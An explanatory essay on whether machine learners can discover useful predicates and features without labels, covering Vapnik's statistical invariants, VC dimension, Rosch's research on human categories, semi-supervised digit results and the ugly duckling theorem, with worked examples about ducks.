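# Learning predicates and features without labels as a route to human-like concepts

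## What are predicates, features and concepts, and what is in dispute?

According to the duck test, an animal that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Vladimir Vapnik, a mathematician and co-inventor of the support vector machine (a standard method for sorting data into classes), uses this proverb to explain what he thinks machine learning lacks. Machine learning programs work out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and they usually need far more examples than people do. The duck test uses only three remarks about ducks, and Vapnik calls remarks of this kind predicates.

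Vapnik discussed the duck proverb with Lex Fridman in the *Lex Fridman Podcast*'s first and second *Vladimir Vapnik* episodes, in November 2018 and February 2020. He considers "looks like a duck" a general predicate because "looks like" works equally well for horses or for patients with a certain disease. "Swims like a duck" is more specific, since whoever chose it already knew something about ducks and other birds. "Plays chess like a duck" is a legal predicate but a useless one. No bird plays chess, so the predicate has the same value for every bird and can't help distinguish ducks from the rest.

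The mathematics accepts the chess predicate as readily as the swimming one, which means that the choice between them has to come from somewhere else. On the slides of a lecture from January 2020, Vapnik (2020), in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, wrote that how to choose predicates is the only question left open, and that its answer "forms intelligent content of learning". When Fridman put it to him that the essence of intelligence is the discovery of good predicates, he agreed. Could a machine make such discoveries? Vapnik first replied that he did not know, and then: "I don't think that machine can do." His reason is that almost any function can serve as a predicate, so the supply is infinite and nothing marks the good ones in advance. (The ugly duckling theorem, a result about counting shared properties, raises a similar difficulty.)

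Vapnik accepts that a machine can search for predicates, but he doubts that the procedure he described, which he calls brute force, would find the smartest ones. The procedure is to look for a region of the data where the current rule contradicts the evidence, make membership of that region a new predicate, and solve the problem again. On a diabetes data set, this lowered the error rate from 22.73% to 22.07%.

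Vapnik also hopes that there are only a few good predicates. His model is Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar who in 1928 described folk tales with 31 recurring units of plot, which others later applied to films and television serials. Propp's list is some evidence that a small vocabulary can describe many stories, but it is little evidence about pictures, for which Vapnik could name only symmetry and a vaguer notion of "structure" that he did not know how to formalise.

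### The terms, with birds

In logic, a predicate is a property that an object has or lacks. For example, "is a bird" is true of a duck and false of a bat. Vapnik's predicates are functions that return a number, such as a score for how much webbing shows between the toes in a photograph. A learner averages this score over the photographs that people have labelled "duck", then keeps only the candidate rules for which the photographs classified as ducks have the same average. Vapnik calls this requirement a statistical invariant and the remaining rules the admissible set. Because fewer rules remain, the learner needs fewer examples to choose among them.

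A feature is a quantity computed from the input that a learner can use. The webbing score could be a feature too, if the learner used it as an input to the rule. Vapnik insisted in the lecture that features and predicates are very different, because each added predicate shrinks the set of rules under consideration, while each added feature enlarges it by giving the rules more to work with. The same function can serve as either, depending on how the learner uses it. Learning without labels produces features, and whether any of them would make good predicates is a further question.

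An attribute is a property that people name or annotate, such as "webbed feet" or "striped belly" in a field guide. A concept is what lets a person or machine recognise members of a kind, including new ones, and infer their unseen properties. Someone with the concept of a duck can recognise an unfamiliar breed as a duck and will expect it to float.

Most of these learners are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple adjustable units. A network turns a photograph of a duck into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called its representation or embedding of the photograph. Nobody can tell by looking at the list whether it encodes "duck", so researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its representations of some labelled photographs of birds, and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and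 outputs "duck" if the total is high enough.

In supervised learning, people label the data, for instance by writing "duck" or "goose" under each picture. In unsupervised learning, the program gets only the pictures. Self-supervised learning is a type of unsupervised learning in which the training task comes from the data. For example, a network can be trained to predict a bird's covered head from the rest of the picture.

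Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. If every duck in the training pictures sits on a pond and every hen stands on grass, then "ducks have flat bills" and "ducks are the birds with water around them" fit equally well. More pictures of the same sort won't rule out either generalisation, so the choice between them has to come from the learner's inductive bias.

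### What psychologists found about human concepts

Judging whether a machine's concepts resemble human ones requires knowing what human concepts are like, and they turn out not to be definitions. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested Wittgenstein's idea that the things one word covers may overlap like the members of a family, without all sharing any one trait. In the study, 400 students listed attributes of individual members of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 20 members per category and a minute and a half for each member. In four categories exactly one attribute held for all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were mostly poor definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things.

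Rosch and Mervis used the same lists to explain why some members seem better examples than others. They weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, then added up the weights for each member. The members with high totals were the ones that other people had rated as typical. The six categories did not include birds, but the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* applies the account to them. A robin is small, flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do, whereas a penguin has none of these attributes and swims with fin-like wings. People are also inconsistent about borderline cases. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two sessions. They consistently judged that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed with one another about cases like bookends and often changed their answers between sessions.

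People also prefer some levels of generality to others. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called the preferred level the basic level and explained it through cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Animals as a whole share too few attributes for the category to be informative. Mallards share many, but other ducks have nearly all of them too, so they do little to distinguish mallards. Total cue validity is highest at a level in between. That level is less certain for living things than for furniture. Rosch and colleagues chose their materials on the assumption that kinds such as "eagle" and "sparrow" would be basic, but *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) gives "bird" as the basic level that the research settled on. If so, "duck" is a little too specific to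 be basic, though a better candidate than "mallard". Tanaka and Taylor (1991) asked how far the basic level depends on structure in the world and how far on the mind of the perceiver.

Rosch and colleagues leaned towards the view that categories reflect structure in the world. They argued that attributes do not occur independently. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are. They were arguing against a view they quote from the anthropologist Edmund Leach, that a small child perceives a continuum and learns from others to divide it up with names. If Rosch and colleagues are right, unlabelled data contain structure that a learner could find, because feathers and wings occur together whether or not anyone says "bird". But their evidence on attributes comes from university students who already had the categories and wrote the attributes down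 in English, so it does not show that a learner starting from pixels would arrive at feathers and wings as the things to correlate.

### Where might useful predicates come from?

Vapnik's answer is to learn from a teacher as well as from data. He presented a method for doing this in a May 2018 lecture, which NYU Tandon's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture* reports, and quoted a Japanese proverb that one day with a great teacher is better than a thousand days of diligent study. He considers a piano teacher's advice to "play like a butterfly" a predicate of sorts, which doesn't mention notes or fingers but changes the playing at once. He also told Fridman about an experiment in which a specialist in Russian poetry described some 50 to 100 handwritten digits in poetic images. He said a learning program trained on the digits and these descriptions did much better than one trained on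 the digits alone.

Research on children gives some support to the idea that predicates come from a teacher. Laura Schulz, a cognitive scientist at MIT, stresses in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that children ask questions, interpret gestures and learn through rich exchanges with other people, without needing millions of examples. But this doesn't explain how the teacher got the predicates, and Vapnik says he does not know. He suggests only that a person picks "swims" from knowing ducks, other birds and animals in general. That knowledge might come from further teaching, or equally from years of looking at animals.

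Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, has pursued the second possibility for much of his career. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he agrees with Vapnik that what matters is finding the information useful for prediction and discarding the rest, which he argues is at the root of intelligence. He gives the example of the planets, whose apparent backward motion across the sky becomes predictable once one describes them and the Earth as circling the Sun. Unlike Vapnik, he thinks a machine can find such descriptions by itself, if its training rewards it for predicting one part of its input from another at a suitably abstract level. According to The Sector's *Babies use 'helpless' phase to build powerful neurological foundations*, one research team proposes that human infants similarly use their helpless months to learn general patterns before they have any task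 to perform. LeCun expects to need a few conceptual breakthroughs as well as more data and larger networks.

A third group of researchers looks to biases that exist before learning begins. Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, argues that human intelligence rests on a small number of abstract, innate systems of core knowledge, which cover objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings. None of these systems is specific to ducks, but one that picks out agents would at least direct attention to the bird rather than the pond. Bai, Hafri, Izard and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Core Perception* that sophisticated perception explains many of the infant results better than early reasoning does. In machines, the designer supplies such biases instead of evolution. LeCun's convolutional networks apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, so they treat a duck on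 the left and a duck on the right the same way. Vapnik counts this as a single predicate, put in by hand.

Hardly anyone holds one of these views in a pure form. Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, points out that the best-known believers in innate structure all have theories of learning, and Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes present-day nativism as mostly concerned with innate learning mechanisms. LeCun holds that no intelligence can be completely general, since any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The disagreement is about how much must be built in before learning starts, and whether somebody must then point out what is worth noticing. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, note that infants often extract complex visual concepts with little or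 no supervision, and from relatively few examples compared with current networks. The first finding is hard to explain if predicates must come from a teacher, and the second if they come from sheer quantity of data.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a network trained on unlabelled pictures "has the concept of a duck" can mean any of three things.

To say that a network has learned a category may mean that a linear probe can read the category off the network's representation, for example by telling ducks from other birds. This is the easiest claim to test and the weakest. The probe is trained on labels, so a person has already picked out one distinction among the countless others that the same representation would support. The probe's success shows that the information is present in a convenient form, but not that the network had singled it out.

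A stronger claim is that single features match human attributes. For example, one quantity inside the network would rise when a picture shows webbed feet and stay low otherwise. A probe can succeed even if this claim is false, because it may be adding up hundreds of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. A feature that did match would be a natural candidate for a predicate learned without labels, although someone would still have to pick it out from the other features. Rosch and Mervis conceded, however, that separate attributes of the kind their students listed might be "an analytic myth", since how people perceive an attribute may always depend on what surrounds it. If so, a poor match between features and attributes would not count heavily against the network.

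The strongest claim is that the system uses the category as people do. Such a system would rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, recognise a duck in a line drawing, and extend a fact about one duck to other ducks more readily than to hens. Neither of the weaker claims implies any of this. For example, a network could contain an accurate detector for webbed feet and still sort its pictures by whether they show water.

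## How can a good predicate reduce the number of examples needed?

A learner that chooses among many rules needs many examples, because some bad rule will fit a small number of examples by luck. Vapnik's case for predicates starts from this fact, and Vapnik and Izmailov (2019), in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, built a method around it called Learning Using Statistical Invariants (LUSI). The learner uses predicates to discard unsuitable rules, then picks the remaining rule that best fits the examples.

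### Measuring the size of a set of rules

Most sets of rules are infinite, so counting the rules doesn't help. Vapnik instead measures a set by the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. This number is called the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Suppose we plot three birds on a chart of weight against bill width, not all in a line. There are eight ways to label them "duck" or "not duck", and for each one, some straight line separates the ducks from the other birds. Any four birds have at least one labelling that no straight line can produce, so the VC dimension of straight lines on this chart is three.

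If a set of rules can fit any labelling of 100 birds, then finding a rule in it that fits 100 birds is no evidence that the rule will fit the next bird. Vapnik puts a number on this. For a rule that makes no mistakes on ℓ training examples, the guaranteed ceiling on its error rate for new examples is of the order of

(h − ln η) / ℓ,

where h is the VC dimension and η is the small probability that the guarantee fails. Cutting h from 100 to 10 thus cuts the number of examples needed for the same guarantee to roughly a tenth. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real learners often do far better than it promises, so it's safer to read it as giving the direction of the effect than its size.

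### From weak convergence to an invariant

Let f(x) be the learner's estimate of the probability that bird x is a duck, and f₀(x) the true probability. As examples accumulate, f can approach f₀ in two ways. In strong convergence, the squared gap between f and f₀, averaged over all birds, shrinks to zero. In weak convergence, the average of φ(x)f(x) approaches the average of φ(x)f₀(x) for every function φ.

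Strong convergence implies weak convergence, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose a rule's score switches between too high and too low each time a bird's weight changes by a gram. Its averages over any broad range of weights are right, though it is wrong about nearly every bird. Vapnik's theory prevents endless switching by requiring the candidate rules to be smooth (technically, to lie in a compact set), and weak convergence then implies strong convergence. Vapnik uses weak convergence to select the set of candidate rules and strong convergence to select one rule from that set.

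No learner can check the averages for every function φ, since there are infinitely many. LUSI checks a handful, which are the predicates. It also replaces averages over all birds with sums over the training examples, so that each predicate gives one equation, the statistical invariant:

Σ φ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) = Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if bird i is a duck and 0 if it isn't. The right side adds up the predicate over the birds that people labelled as ducks. The left side adds it up over all the birds, weighting each by the probability the rule assigns to its being a duck. With the simplest predicate, φ(x) = 1, the equation requires the expected number of ducks to equal the number of ducks in the training set. With φ(x) = x, it requires the ducks according to the rule to have the same average measurements as the labelled ducks. The rules that satisfy all the equations form the admissible set.

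### A worked example with ten birds

Suppose the training set has ten birds, four of which are ducks. The four ducks and a coot swim, and the other five birds do not. The rule gives each bird a score between 0 and 1.

"Is a bird" has the value 1 for all ten, so the ten scores must add up to 4. "Swims" has the value 1 for the five swimmers, four of which are ducks, so the swimmers' scores must also add up to 4. The scores of the five birds that don't swim must therefore add up to 0, and since no score can be negative, each of them is 0. The swimmers' scores average 0.8. "Plays chess" has the value 0 for every bird, so its equation is 0 = 0 and rules out no scores.

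Suppose, for simplicity, that every score must be exactly 0 or 1. There are then 1,024 ways to score ten birds. The predicate "is a bird" leaves the 210 ways that count four of them as ducks. Adding "swims" leaves five, each of which counts four of the five swimmers as ducks. One of these is correct, and the other four mistake the coot for a duck and leave out a real duck. Adding "quacks", which is true only of the four ducks, leaves just the correct one.

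A good predicate has to remove rules that would fail on new birds and keep the ones that would succeed. A predicate can shrink the set of rules without doing this. For example, "is bird number three" is a legal predicate, and its invariant forces the score of bird number three to equal its label. Ten such predicates would leave only the correct scores for the ten birds, but the learner would know nothing about an eleventh bird.

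### Choosing a rule from the admissible set

To choose among the admissible rules, LUSI minimises a measure of how badly each one fits the labels. Write Y for the list of labels, F for the list of the rule's scores on the same examples, and Φₖ for the list of values of the k-th predicate. The learner then solves this problem:

minimise (Y − F)ᵀ V (Y − F), subject to ΦₖᵀF = ΦₖᵀY for every predicate k.

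If V is the identity matrix, the quantity to minimise is the sum of squared errors. In Vapnik's version, V also has entries for pairs of examples, and these are larger when the two examples are close together. The quantity is therefore larger when two neighbouring birds both have scores that are too low than when one score is too low and the other too high.

The learner still needs a family of rules to search. Vapnik uses rules that score a new bird by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training birds, with one weight per training bird. A cap on the size of the weights keeps the rules smooth and the family's VC dimension finite. The problem then has a unique solution, which the learner can find by solving linear equations.

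Exact equations are often too strict, so an approximate version replaces the constraints with a penalty for each predicate, equal to the square of Σ φ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)). If a rule gives all five swimmers 0.8, it is 0.2 too low on each of the four ducks and 0.8 too high on the coot. These errors cancel, so the penalty for "swims" is zero. If it gives all five 0.5, the errors add up to 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. The penalty therefore rises with systematic errors among the birds that a predicate picks out, but not with errors that cancel. Neural networks can use the same penalty, with a small change to how they pass errors back through their layers during training.

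### What can an invariant add to the labels?

In the ten-bird example, invariants can't help the learner choose among rules that fit the labels, because it already has the labels of all ten birds. Any rule that reproduces those labels makes the two sides of each equation identical, so it satisfies every possible invariant. In the earlier example of ducks on ponds and hens on grass, the rules "flat bill" and "water around it" both fit all the labels, so both satisfy the invariants for "webbed feet", "quacks" and any other predicate computed on those pictures.

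Liu, Fokoué and Krutz (2025), in *Learning Using Statistical Invariants*, conclude that predicates mostly constrain a model's output instead of narrowing the set of admissible rules, and that the improvements are marginal and depend on special conditions. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten 8s and 9s, which differ mainly in the lower half of the image. They used the total brightness of that half as a predicate, hoping to make the network rely more on the pixels there. A map of the pixels it relied on showed no such shift, but randomly blanking pixels in the upper half during training did produce one. In another experiment, a method using eleven of the generic predicates that Vapnik recommends was the least accurate of the four compared.

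The objection is correct for a learner that fits every label perfectly. But when labels contain mistakes, or when the cap on the weights stops a rule from fitting every example, the learner must make some errors, and the invariants affect which ones. A learner whose average prediction is right among swimmers may well do better on new birds than one whose average is wrong, though this benefit is smaller than the one Vapnik describes.

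The benefit can be larger if one side of the equation contains information from outside the training labels. *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the right side as a known number in its definition, but in practice estimates it from the training labels, as Vapnik does. Suppose instead that an ornithologist tells the learner that 80% of the swimming birds in a county are ducks. A learner with only three labelled birds could use that figure as the right side, though it could not have obtained it from those three labels.

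The left side can also use outside information, because computing it requires only birds, their predicate values and the rule's scores, not labels. A learner could therefore average over thousands of unlabelled photographs, including some of herons standing in ponds. The rule "water around it" would count those herons as ducks, so the average webbing score of its supposed ducks would fall below that of the labelled ducks. The invariant would then exclude this rule and keep the rule about bills. Vapnik's experiments don't test this possibility, because they use the same labelled examples on both sides.

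### Predicates against features

Vapnik's contrast between predicates and features is easiest to check with linear rules, the kind a linear probe uses. Each new feature adds a weight for the learner to adjust, which lets it fit more labellings. Each invariant is an equation the weights must satisfy, so it leaves one fewer number to adjust, unless it follows from earlier ones. With 100 features and 20 independent invariants, the learner has 80 numbers to adjust instead of 100.

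The part about features needs a qualification from Vapnik's own theorem. For inputs of bounded length, the VC dimension of linear rules is at most one more than the number of features or a cap C on the squared size of the weights, whichever is smaller. If C is 20, going from 100 features to 1,000 leaves the bound at 21. More features therefore enlarge the set of rules only if the learner is free to give them all large weights. This is one reason a linear probe can work on a representation of several hundred numbers with fairly few labels.

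Mathematically, any feature that a network learned without labels can serve as a predicate, as the webbing score does. For the invariant to help, it must be possible to estimate the feature's average over ducks from a few labelled examples. If the webbing score has a standard deviation of σ among ducks, its average over four ducks will typically be off by half of σ, and its average over 60 ducks by about an eighth of σ. An exact constraint built on four ducks would force the rule to reproduce a number that is probably wrong, so the approximate version is better there. The score must also differ from the predicates already in use, since a near copy of "swims" would repeat an equation that the learner already has.

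The hardest condition to meet is that the feature's connection with ducks holds beyond the training pictures. A network trained on photographs may well produce a feature for "water in the background", whose average over the labelled ducks is easy to estimate. But if the new photographs come from a farmyard, the invariant for that feature will make the rule less accurate.

Vapnik also argues in his slides that good predicates must exist. Since any function can be a predicate, one or several "smart" predicates must define the optimal solution. This is true but gives little help. If his algorithm puts all its weight on a single predicate, it produces a rule that sums similarities to the training examples, weighted by the predicate's values up to a common scale. The smart predicate would be the one whose values are the weights of the best rule, so anyone who could write it down would already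 have solved the problem.

### What Vapnik's experiments found

Vapnik claims that LUSI methods need fewer training examples than standard approaches to reach the same performance. In the most direct evidence on his slides, he compared a standard support vector machine (SVM) with a method that uses both the V matrix and invariants, varying the number of training examples on two data sets. One contains medical records for predicting diabetes. The other, MAGIC, contains telescope recordings for telling gamma rays from other particles.

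| Data set | Training examples | Error of SVM | Error with V matrix and invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 71 | 28.42% | 27.52% |
| Diabetes | 151 | 26.97% | 24.56% |
| Diabetes | 304 | 26.35% | 23.78% |
| Diabetes | 612 | 25.43% | 22.60% |
| MAGIC | 242 | 20.51% | 17.35% |
| MAGIC | 491 | 20.93% | 15.91% |
| MAGIC | 955 | 18.89% | 15.19% |
| MAGIC | 1,903 | 18.03% | 14.25% |

On the diabetes data, Vapnik's method made fewer errors with 151 patients than the SVM did with 612. On the telescope data, it did better with 242 recordings than the SVM did with 1,903. It used about a quarter as many examples in the first case and an eighth as many in the second, which is the kind of effect we'd expect from the theory. But the new method adds both predicates and the V matrix, and we can't tell from the table how much each contributed to the gain. On the diabetes data, the gain was also smallest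 with the fewest examples, where predicates should help most.

The digit experiments isolate the effect of the predicates because Vapnik set V to the identity matrix. He trained a neural network on 1,000 images, 100 for each digit, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. He then added predicates that measure how closely an image matches a cosine pattern of light and dark ripples. One cosine predicate lowered the error from 3.4% to 3.3%. Sixteen of them, with ripples of different widths in both directions, lowered it to 2.8%. In a separate run, the constant predicate φ(x) = 1, which only requires the right number of each digit, lowered the error from 3.1% to 2.9%.

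On the full test set, a fall from 3.4% to 2.8% means about 280 mistakes instead of 340. That is a useful improvement, but some of it may be chance. The slides list the same settings for all three experiments, yet the plain network's error was 3.1% in one and 3.4% in the other two. That 0.3-point difference is half the size of the largest gain. Cosine patterns are also about as generic as predicates can be, since they would apply equally to photographs. If they help, even predicates that involve no insight into digits have some value, but the experiment doesn't test Vapnik's idea that a few insightful ones would be very valuable.

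### Is a search for contradictions automatic discovery?

Vapnik's brute-force procedure, which looks for regions where the current rule contradicts the evidence, comes closest to having a machine find its own predicates. In the diabetes example, the region was a rectangle on a chart of body mass index against blood glucose. Suppose the rule predicted 20 sick patients in the rectangle, but 30 were labeled sick. The new invariant would require the learner to find a rule that predicted 30. Vapnik compares this to physics, where researchers look for observations that the current theory gets wrong and then repair the theory.

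The resulting fall in the error rate is small, at 0.66 percentage points. If these are the widely used Pima diabetes records, which cover 768 patients, Vapnik's training set of 562 would leave about 200 for testing. The improvement would then amount to between one and two more patients classified correctly per test, although averaging over many random splits could still make such a difference reliable.

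A computer could run this search automatically, trying thousands of rectangles and keeping the one with the worst contradiction. The search would still be supervised, because a contradiction is a mismatch between the rule's predictions and the labels. It also depends on people's earlier decisions to measure glucose and body mass index and to use rectangles as predicates. In a space of pixels, a rectangle would mean something like "these two pixels are both dark", which is unlikely to correspond to anything about ducks.

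When a search covers thousands of rectangles but has few labelled patients, some rectangles will contain more sick patients than expected just by chance. An invariant for one of these would make the rule reproduce that chance excess. Checking each candidate on more labelled patients guards against this, but it uses up the examples that predicates were supposed to save.

### The challenge of 600 examples

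Vapnik ended his 2020 lecture with a challenge to find a small set of predicates that would match the error of deep networks on MNIST using just 600 training images, 60 for each digit. Deep networks reach an error of about 0.5% when trained on all 60,000 images. Vapnik's own result fell short of the challenge, with an error of 2.8% using 1,000 images.

Some of the predicates he suggested measure how an image changes under a small shift, rotation or stretch. Others measure symmetry by comparing an image with its mirror image, after allowing for small distortions of this kind. By this measure, a neatly written 8 would be nearly symmetric and a 7 would not. The slides include no test of these predicates on the digits.

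If the other 59,400 images can be used without their labels, methods published before Vapnik posed the challenge already come close to the target error, and one almost reaches it. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014), Kingma and colleagues trained networks to model how digit images vary while also learning from a few labels, and reached an error of 2.59% with 600 labels. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015), Rasmus and colleagues reached 1.06% with only 100 labels by also training the network to remove added noise. A year later, Sajjadi and colleagues reported 0.55%, also with 100 labels, by penalising their network for changing its answer when they randomly altered an image.

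Clustering methods train with no labels at all. In *Invariant Information Clustering* (2019), Ji and colleagues trained a network to sort images of digits into ten groups so that an image and a distorted copy of it landed in the same group. The best version put 99.2% of the digits in the right group. The researchers needed labels only to match each group to a digit.

Read literally, Vapnik's terms exclude such results, because he wrote "600 examples" and an unlabelled image is still an example. This restriction is a little odd given where he thinks predicates come from. A person who proposes symmetry as a predicate has seen far more than 600 shapes, and the challenge doesn't count those. A program that learned its predicates from unlabelled digits would be drawing on experience in much the same way, and its results would bear directly on whether machines can find predicates.

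The requirement of a small set of predicates is harder to meet. None of these methods produces a short list of functions that another learner could use. What they learned is spread over a whole network, and much of their success comes from distortions that the researchers chose because they knew that a slightly tilted 4 is still a 4. To meet the challenge in Vapnik's sense, a program would have to extract a few functions from the unlabelled images. A separate learner would then have to impose them as invariants and reach 0.5% error with 600 labelled digits. If the learner did as well with randomly chosen functions, its success could not be attributed to the extracted predicates.

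### How later work chooses predicates

In most extensions of LUSI since 2020, people propose the predicates and a program selects among them. *SETrLUSI* (Li, Song and Shao, 2025) applies LUSI to transfer learning, in which a learner with few labels for one task also uses data from related tasks. Li and colleagues designed a pool of predicates by hand. In each round, their program draws predicates at random from the pool, trains a simple classifier with each, and keeps the classifier that makes the fewest errors on labelled examples from the new task. At the end, all the kept classifiers vote. The procedure can tolerate bad predicates, which Li and colleagues expect in the pool, but it needs some good ones.

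A statistical method from outside LUSI ranks candidates instead of drawing them at random. *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data* (Mukhopadhyay, 2022) models how two variables depend on each other by requiring certain averages to match the data, the same kind of constraint as an invariant. Mukhopadhyay objects that the classical approach assumes the right constraints are already known, which he thinks may suit physics but not building models from data. His program measures the strength of many candidate constraints, sorts them, and keeps the strongest, with a penalty for each one it adds to avoid keeping those that reflect noise. The candidates are products of polynomials, so the program can find only patterns that such polynomials describe. If one of the two variables is the class label, ranking the constraints requires labelled data.

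Zhu and colleagues come nearest to getting predicates from unlabelled data. Their program uses k-means, a standard method that groups nearby examples without using their labels. It then imposes a separate invariant for each cluster, based on a number that describes where each example lies in relation to the rest of the data. In tests with linear rules against four related classifiers, it had the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 of 13 data sets. On two of the 11, every method had the same accuracy, and on a third it led by 0.02 percentage points. The largest gain was on records of hepatitis patients, where its accuracy was 86.31%, compared with 84.67% for the next best method.

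The program still uses labels to choose the number of clusters. It tries several numbers, from a single cluster to one per example, and keeps the one that gives the best accuracy on labelled data held back from training. With one cluster per example and a predicate equal to 1 for each example, every example has its own predicate, like "is bird number three", so the method becomes an ordinary least-squares classifier.

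## Can the data alone show which predicates are useful?

A learner without labels might group the birds that have the most properties in common and use those common properties as its predicates. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this plan fails if every possible predicate counts equally, because a cygnet then resembles a duckling exactly as much as two ducklings resemble each other. He called his result the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

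### The ugly duckling theorem

The theorem is about predicates in the logical sense, which are either true or false of a thing. Suppose a nest holds two ducklings and a cygnet, and the cygnet hatched last. Two predicates that are true of exactly the same birds count as one, so "is a cygnet" and "hatched last" are the same predicate. There are therefore only eight predicates, one for each possible set of the three birds, including the empty set.

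| Example of the predicate | First duckling | Second duckling | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays chess | no | no | no |
| Hatched first | yes | no | no |
| Hatched second | no | yes | no |
| Hatched last | no | no | yes |
| Will grow up to be a duck | yes | yes | no |
| Hatched first or last | yes | no | yes |
| Did not hatch first | no | yes | yes |
| Is a bird | yes | yes | yes |

Each pair of birds shares two predicates. One is "is a bird", which all three share. The other is "will grow up to be a duck" for the two ducklings, "hatched first or last" for the first duckling and the cygnet, and "did not hatch first" for the second duckling and the cygnet. "Hatched first or last" seems a contrived similarity, but it counts the same as the others.

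In general, a predicate over n distinguishable objects amounts to a yes or no for each object, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. Two objects share a predicate if both have a yes. The other n − 2 objects can have either answer, so every pair shares the same number of predicates, 2ⁿ⁻². By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of neither object, so any two objects agree on exactly half of all predicates. With ten birds, there are 1,024 predicates, and every pair shares 256.

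A short list of starting features doesn't help if the learner may combine them freely. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps points out that k yes-or-no features allow 2ᵏ different descriptions and 2 to the power 2ᵏ logical functions of those descriptions. Three features, such as webbed feet, swimming and white plumage, give 256 functions. A brown duck matches a white duck on two of the three features and a white hen on none, but it matches each of them on 128 of the 256 functions, because half of the functions give the same answer for any two different descriptions.

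The problem also applies to Vapnik's predicates, which return numbers. A yes-or-no property is a function with the values 1 and 0, so allowing other numbers only adds candidates.

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". *Respects for Similarity*, by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, explains his objection that "A is similar to B" means little until someone adds in what respect. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener learns almost nothing until she adds that both are keen chess players. The relevant respects also change with the person and the purpose. In Goodman's example of airport luggage, a spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where the bags are going.

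In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin compared plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and also less than 10,001 kilograms. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and both can be dropped. Their shared attributes and their differences are both endless. Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity can't explain why people have the categories they do, and proposed that people's theories about the world determine which attributes matter.

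One defence of similarity is that people agree fairly well when they rate how similar things are, and that their ratings help predict how they will categorise new things. But as Medin and colleagues note, a critic can reply that experimenters and participants share the same natural constraints on what they notice, so their agreement leaves those constraints unexplained. This reply matters more for machines than for people, since nothing guarantees that a network shares the constraints.

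### Are only some properties real?

Someone might object that most of the predicates in the count don't correspond to real properties. On this view, growing up to be a duck is a real property of a bird, but "hatched first or last" is only a form of words. Ben Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* tests several versions of this objection. As an illustration, he measures resemblance by the number of properties that two things share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If every predicate counts as a property, any two birds in the nest score 2/6, or one third, and the score is the same for any other finite number of objects.

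If the only real properties are those that something has, "plays chess" is removed from the list, but no two birds shared that predicate anyway, so every pair still scores one third. If only the most specific properties are real, such as "hatched first" in the nest, each bird has exactly one property, which no other bird has, so every pair scores zero.

David Armstrong took a more moderate view. He rejected "or" properties and "not" properties, but accepted "and" properties as long as something has them. Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, shows that this view also leaves too few real properties. Suppose "swims" and "has webbed feet" are both real properties. Ducks have both, so "swims and has webbed feet" is real as well. But a bird swims if and only if it swims, or swims and has webbed feet. "Swims" is therefore an "or" combination of two real properties, which Armstrong does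 not allow unless the two are the same property. The same argument applies to "has webbed feet", so all three must be one property. Each bird then has only one real property, and different birds again have nothing in common.

Blumson doesn't prove that every short list of properties fails. Physics has a short list that includes the masses and charges of particles, but two ducks don't resemble each other in those respects any more than a duck resembles a hen. Even if philosophers found a better list, a learner would face another difficulty. People who believe in such lists usually hold that only investigation can show which properties are on them, so the learner would have to discover the list from data it couldn't interpret without the list.

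### Can weights solve the problem?

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates but weight them by how natural or important they are. Suppose "is a bird" has weight 0, because it is true of everything in the nest. "Hatched first or last" and "did not hatch first" have weight ½, and the rest have weight 1. The predicates that both ducklings have then total 1, and the predicates that at least one of them has total 4. For either duckling and the cygnet, the totals are ½ and 4. The ducklings therefore resemble each other twice as much as either resembles the cygnet.

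This avoids the absurd conclusion only because we chose weights that avoid it. If "will grow up to be a duck" and "hatched first or last" swap weights, the first duckling and the cygnet become the most similar pair. Giving "striped" enough weight also makes a zebra more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse.

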